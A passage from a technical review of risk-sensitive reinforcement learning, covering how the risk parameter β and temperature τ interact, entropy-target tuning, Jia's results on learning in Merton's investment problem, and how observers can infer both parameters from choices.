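| Erdős' minimum overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 | 1.62 |

The differences in diversity are large, but the gains in reward are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each comes from a single training run. The rewards are also well below those from the longer runs, except on circle packing, where the result matches the best known. On the first inequality, a reward of 0.6406 corresponds to a bound of 1.561, compared with the 1.503 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached.

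In an ablation on circle packing, Riaz and colleagues removed the term that keeps the adapters apart. Disagreement fell by a factor of more than 3,000, and the best reward dropped back to 2.6302. They conclude that the bonus had vanished, but their formula standardises U, which restores its scale however small the disagreement is. The adapters in that run therefore more likely received a full-sized bonus for noise.

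## Choosing the two parameters and inferring them from behaviour

### Comparing values between papers

Both parameters depend on the units of reward, so a published τ or β means little without the reward scale. Ito and Kashima's most risk-averse pendulum agent had β = −0.02, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' pessimistic planner had β = −400, but the two papers measure reward in different units. The product βτ, which doesn't depend on the units, is −0.002 for the pendulum agent and −133 or −36 for the planner, depending on τ.

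The product βτ relates the two parameters to each other but not to the size of the returns, so agents with the same product can behave very differently. For example, consider three agents with βτ = −0.5 and a uniform reference policy, each choosing between a sure return of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of returning 2.4 or 0. The agent with τ = 0.5 and β = −1 gambles 31% of the time. The agent with τ = 5 and β = −0.1 gambles 51% of the time, and the agent with τ = 0.05 and β = −10 gambles less than once in 100 million decisions. Predicting behaviour therefore requires a second number, such as β times the standard deviation of the return.

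A designer can also set β and τ by deciding how the agent should behave in two choices. If it should be indifferent between the sure 1 and the gamble, β has to be about −0.28. If it should pick a sure 0.5 over nothing 99% of the time, τ has to be 0.5/log 99, or about 0.11.

### Tuning the temperature to a target entropy

Many implementations of soft actor-critic adjust τ during training. The designer picks a target entropy, and the algorithm raises τ when the policy's average entropy is below the target and lowers τ when it is above. This makes τ depend on β, because β changes the gaps between action values and the algorithm then rescales τ to keep the entropy near the target.

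An agent choosing between two actions meets an entropy target of 0.5 nats when it picks the better one 80% of the time. To meet this target, the tuner has to set τ to the difference between the two actions' values divided by log 4.

| β | Value of the gamble | Gap to the sure 1 | Tuned τ | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| −0.2 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
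| −1 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| −5 | 0.14 | −0.86 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

With a fixed τ, the probability of gambling falls smoothly as β falls. With the tuner, it stays at 80% until β ≈ −0.28, then drops to 20% and stays there. At the drop, the actions are equally good, so no temperature gives the target entropy and the tuner drives τ towards zero.

The usual tuner sets one τ for all states, so risk in one state changes behaviour in others. Suppose half the agent's decisions involve the gamble above and the other half are choices between a sure 1 and a sure 0.6. At β = 0 the tuner settles at τ = 0.22, and the agent takes the 0.6 in 14% of the sure choices. That share rises to 20% at β = −1 and 30% at β = −5, although these choices involve no risk.

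Something similar happens with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where risk aversion normally makes the policy less random. A target entropy fixes the policy's variance, so in the long-horizon example the tuner would have to more than triple τ between β = 0 and β = −0.4. Varying β with the tuner on therefore changes τ as well. Reporting the final τ, or repeating the comparison at a fixed τ, would separate their effects.

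### Temperature as a learning rate

If a positive τ is there for exploration, its best value should depend on how the agent learns. Jia works this out for a simple continuous-time problem. Under his objective, which has the log-probabilities inside the exponential, the optimal policy is

π(a|t,x) ∝ exp{ [ r(t,x,a) + D_a V(t,x) + (β/2) v_a(t,x) ] / τ }.

D_a V is the expected rate of change of the value under action a, and v_a is the rate at which that action adds variance to the value. The log-odds formula that was approximate for small β is exact here for any β for which the problem has a solution. Over a very short time the change in value is normally distributed, and the entropic risk measure of a normal variable is exactly its mean plus β/2 times its variance. If every action adds variance at the same rate, the variance term cancels and β affects the policy only through V.

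The formula also gives a learning rule without exponentials, which avoids the overflow that occurs in other methods at large |β|. At each step the agent adds (β/2)[V(x′) − V(x)]² to the ordinary prediction error. The rule works only if the value changes little between samples. If the gamble for 2.4 or 0 resolves in a single step at β = −1, the average error is negative whatever the current estimate, so learning would keep lowering the estimate forever.

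Jia analyses the learning process in Merton's investment problem, in which an investor divides wealth W between a bond and a stock. The investor's utility is W^(1−g)/(1−g), where g is relative risk aversion. Since W^(1−g) equals exp[(1−g) log W], this utility is exponential utility of log wealth with β = 1 − g. If the stock's average return exceeds the bond's by m and its volatility is σ, the optimal policy draws the share of wealth in the stock from a normal distribution with mean m/(gσ²) and variance τ/(gσ²).

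The investor doesn't know m or σ and learns from repeated investment periods. Let ψ be the current estimate of the best average share and ψ* the true one. The average update after one period is

(step size) × (τgσ²/2) × (ψ* − ψ).

Halving τ therefore slows learning as much as halving the step size does. At τ = 0 the investor always holds the same share, so the data can't show whether another share would do better, and the average update is zero. A lower τ also makes the updates less noisy. The factor g is 1 − β, so a more risk-averse investor learns faster on average at the same τ and step size.

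Because τ and the step size multiply, they need a joint schedule. Jia proves convergence for two schedules in which their product falls as 1/n after n periods. In the first, τ is constant and the step size falls as 1/n. The squared error of the learned policy also falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and the total loss over N periods grows no faster than (log N)⁴. This total counts only the loss from holding the learned average share, although the investor has to hold random shares to collect the data. In the second schedule, τ and the step size both fall as 1/√n. The total loss then includes the loss from holding random shares and grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors.

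Under the optimal regularised policy, randomness lowers the certainty equivalent of log wealth by τ/2 per year, whatever β is. This loss is large in Jia's simulations, which use m = 0.08, σ = 0.3 and g = 2. With these values, holding the best share of stock instead of only bonds is worth 0.018 per year, while the loss is 0.15 at τ = 0.3, the lowest constant temperature he tried. When τ starts near 1 and falls as 1/√n, the loss drops below the gain from holding stock after about 790 of the 100,000 simulated periods.

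The simulations show both sides of the trade-off. When τ was constant and the loss excluded the randomness, τ = 0.3 gave larger long-run errors than τ = 1 or τ = 3. When τ fell over time and the loss included the randomness, a lower starting value tended to reduce the total loss.

### Risk aversion when data are scarce

In a second experiment, Jia uses β to correct for limited data. The agent has one recorded path of a system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, driven by random actions that do not depend on the state. The agent has to estimate the optimal risk-neutral policy, and a negative β serves only to make that estimate more accurate. As in robust control, the negative β guards against differences between the sample and the true distribution.

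The table shows the mean squared error in the slope of the learned policy, which determines how the action responds to the state. Each cell gives the error at β = 0, then the lowest error among the eight values of β that Jia tried. Each error is an average over 10,000 simulations.

| τ | 100 steps of data | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.37, 0.89 (β = −10) | 0.308, 0.106 (β = −1) | 0.0186, 0.0116 (β = −2) |
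| 1 | 0.92, 0.80 (β = −2) | 0.038, 0.036 (β = −0.5) | 0.0042, 0.0038 (β = −1) |
| 0.3 | 0.299, 0.299 (β = −2) | 0.207, 0.204 (β = −5) | 0.0031, 0.0029 (β = −1) |

Jia concludes that the best degree of risk aversion shrinks as the sample grows. This holds if we compare only the first and last columns, but the decline is not steady in any row. Several of the minima are so shallow that the exact β hardly matters.

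The choice of τ mattered more than risk aversion. Risk aversion cut the error by more than half at τ = 3 with the two smaller samples, but by at most about an eighth at the lower temperatures. With 100 steps of data, a risk-neutral agent at τ = 0.3 had a third of the error of the best risk-averse agent at τ = 3. With 1,000 steps, however, τ = 1 did much better than the lowest temperature, τ = 0.3, where ten times as much data had cut the error by only a third. This looks like the slow learning at low temperatures that Jia proves for Merton's problem, although he doesn't test that explanation here.

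Too much risk aversion did far more harm than too little. With 10,000 steps and τ = 1, moving from β = 0 to β = −20 raised the error from 0.0042 to 10.8. Jia could pick the best β because he knew the true optimum, which a user with a single data set doesn't know. He says that how to choose β from data is an open question for dynamic problems.

### What choices reveal about τ and β

An observer generally cannot infer both parameters from how often an agent takes a single gamble. With a uniform reference policy, the log-odds of taking a gamble X over a sure payment s are [R_β(X) − s]/τ, which is one equation with two unknowns, β and τ.

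Suppose the observer sees the agent take the gamble for 2.4 or 0 over the sure 1 in 31% of decisions. That rate fits τ = 0.5 with β = −1, τ = 0.18 with β = −0.5, and τ = 1.09 with β = −5. Every β below about −0.28 fits with some τ, and observing the same choice more times only makes the estimate of the 31% rate more precise.

Choices between sure payments identify τ separately from β, because the entropic risk measure of a sure payment is the payment itself, whatever β is. If the agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0.5 in 73% of decisions, the log-odds are 1, so τ must be 0.5. The log-odds of choosing the gamble over a sure 1 are −0.79, so the gamble's value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.61. R_β increases with β, so only β = −1 gives this value. With 100 choices of each kind, the standard error is about 0.11 for τ and 0.34 for β.

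The observer could instead vary the sure payment until the agent takes the gamble half the time. That payment is the gamble's certainty equivalent and gives β whatever τ is. The observer can then infer τ from how quickly the frequency of taking the gamble changes as the payment moves around that value.

With real data, the observer needs a wider range of choices. If the reference policy favours one option, the log-odds contain an extra constant, which the observer can separate from τ by using pairs of sure payments with several different gaps. The gambles also need different variances. For small β, the difference in variance between the two options enters the log-odds with weight β/(2τ). If every gamble had the same variance, this term would be another constant, and the observer couldn't tell risk aversion from a habit of choosing the safe option. Extra gambles also test the model, since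 a single β should account for the choices in all of them.

All of this assumes the observer knows the rewards. If the observer sees only behaviour, the reward scale is arbitrary, so the data can determine the product βτ but not β or τ separately.

### When more risk aversion looks like less

Economists often estimate risk aversion with a logit model, which has the form of a Gibbs policy. Many put expected utility in the exponent, whereas the two-parameter backup uses the certainty equivalent there. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that when the exponent contains expected utility, the probability of choosing the riskier option can rise as risk aversion rises.

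Their example is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The table gives the probability of gambling at τ = 1 for the exponential utility (exp(βx) − 1)/β.

| β | Logit on expected utility | Logit on certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.022 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.020 |
| −2 | 0.48 | 0.019 |

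Under strong risk aversion, the utility function is almost flat above small amounts, so all the options have nearly the same utility and the model predicts almost random choice. The certainty equivalent converts utility back into dollars, where the gap between $5 and roughly $1 is still large.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of options in which one is riskier and neither is better at all levels of risk aversion. It arises for both exponential and power utility, and for any independent, identically distributed noise added to the utilities. An observer who sees 28% gambling in the example can't tell β = −0.5 from β = −0.03. Whatever level of risk aversion is estimated, the model can't predict less gambling than the curve's lowest point.

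Certainty equivalents solve the problem whenever one option is a sure payment, because the gamble's certainty equivalent falls as risk aversion rises and the sure payment's does not change. They fail when both options are gambles with the same worst outcome, because both certainty equivalents approach that outcome as risk aversion becomes extreme, so the difference between them approaches zero.

For instance, let one gamble pay 2.4 or 0 with equal probability and another pay 1.2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. At τ = 0.5, the agent picks the first 62% of the time at β = 0, 35% at β = −2, 41% at β = −5 and 48% at β = −20. A β of about −0.9 also gives 41%. At β = −20 the agent still prefers the second gamble, but it values the two so similarly that τ makes its choice nearly random. An experiment meant to measure β should therefore include sure payments. Apesteguia and Ballester also show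 that the problem never arises if the value is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, because that value changes linearly with risk aversion.

Apesteguia and Ballester instead propose a random parameter model, in which a person draws a slightly different risk attitude for each choice and then takes the best option for that attitude. The person then always becomes less likely to choose the riskier option as their average risk aversion rises. But they would never choose a sure 0.5 over a sure 1, so Apesteguia and Ballester add a small probability of choosing the wrong option by mistake. Choices between sure payments can help distinguish this model from one with a policy temperature, because errors become rarer as the gap between the payments grows under a policy temperature but are equally common at every gap in the random parameter model.

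They fitted both models to an earlier experiment in which 253 Danish adults made 7,928 choices between gambles. With power utility, the estimated relative risk aversion was 0.66 for the logit model and 0.75 for the random parameter model. Among the most risk-averse fifth of participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The true values are unknown, so the gap alone doesn't show which model is right, but it widens with risk aversion, as the theory predicts.

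The noise estimates support the same conclusion. The logit model's precision, which plays the role of 1/τ in units of utility, rose from 0.28 for the full sample to 129 for the most risk-averse fifth. In the other model, precision stayed between 2.5 and 2.9. The likelier explanation for the rise is that utility differences shrink as risk aversion increases and the fit compensates by raising the precision, since cautious people are unlikely to choose hundreds of times more precisely than others.

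### Separating attitudes to chance and to an uncertain model

If β can apply to beliefs about the environment as well as to chance, choices with known odds aren't enough to measure both effects. The model of Grau-Moya and colleagues, which they tested only in simulation, suggests a simple experiment with people. The experimenter first uses choices between sure payments to find τ, then measures aversion to chance by offering gambles on a coin the participant knows is fair. Finally, the experimenter offers the same gambles on a coin of unknown bias and varies how many earlier tosses the participant has seen.

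The choice is again between a sure 1 and a gamble for 2.4 or 0. Suppose someone has τ = 0.5 and a β of −1 that acts only on beliefs, and starts out thinking every bias equally likely. They would gamble 49% of the time before seeing any tosses, 57% after five heads and five tails, and 60% when the coin is known to be fair. If β also acted on chance, with the same strength, they would gamble 31% of the time in all three cases. The effect of the evidence is modest, so the experiment would need about 150 choices in each condition for the difference between 49% and 60% to reach two standard errors.
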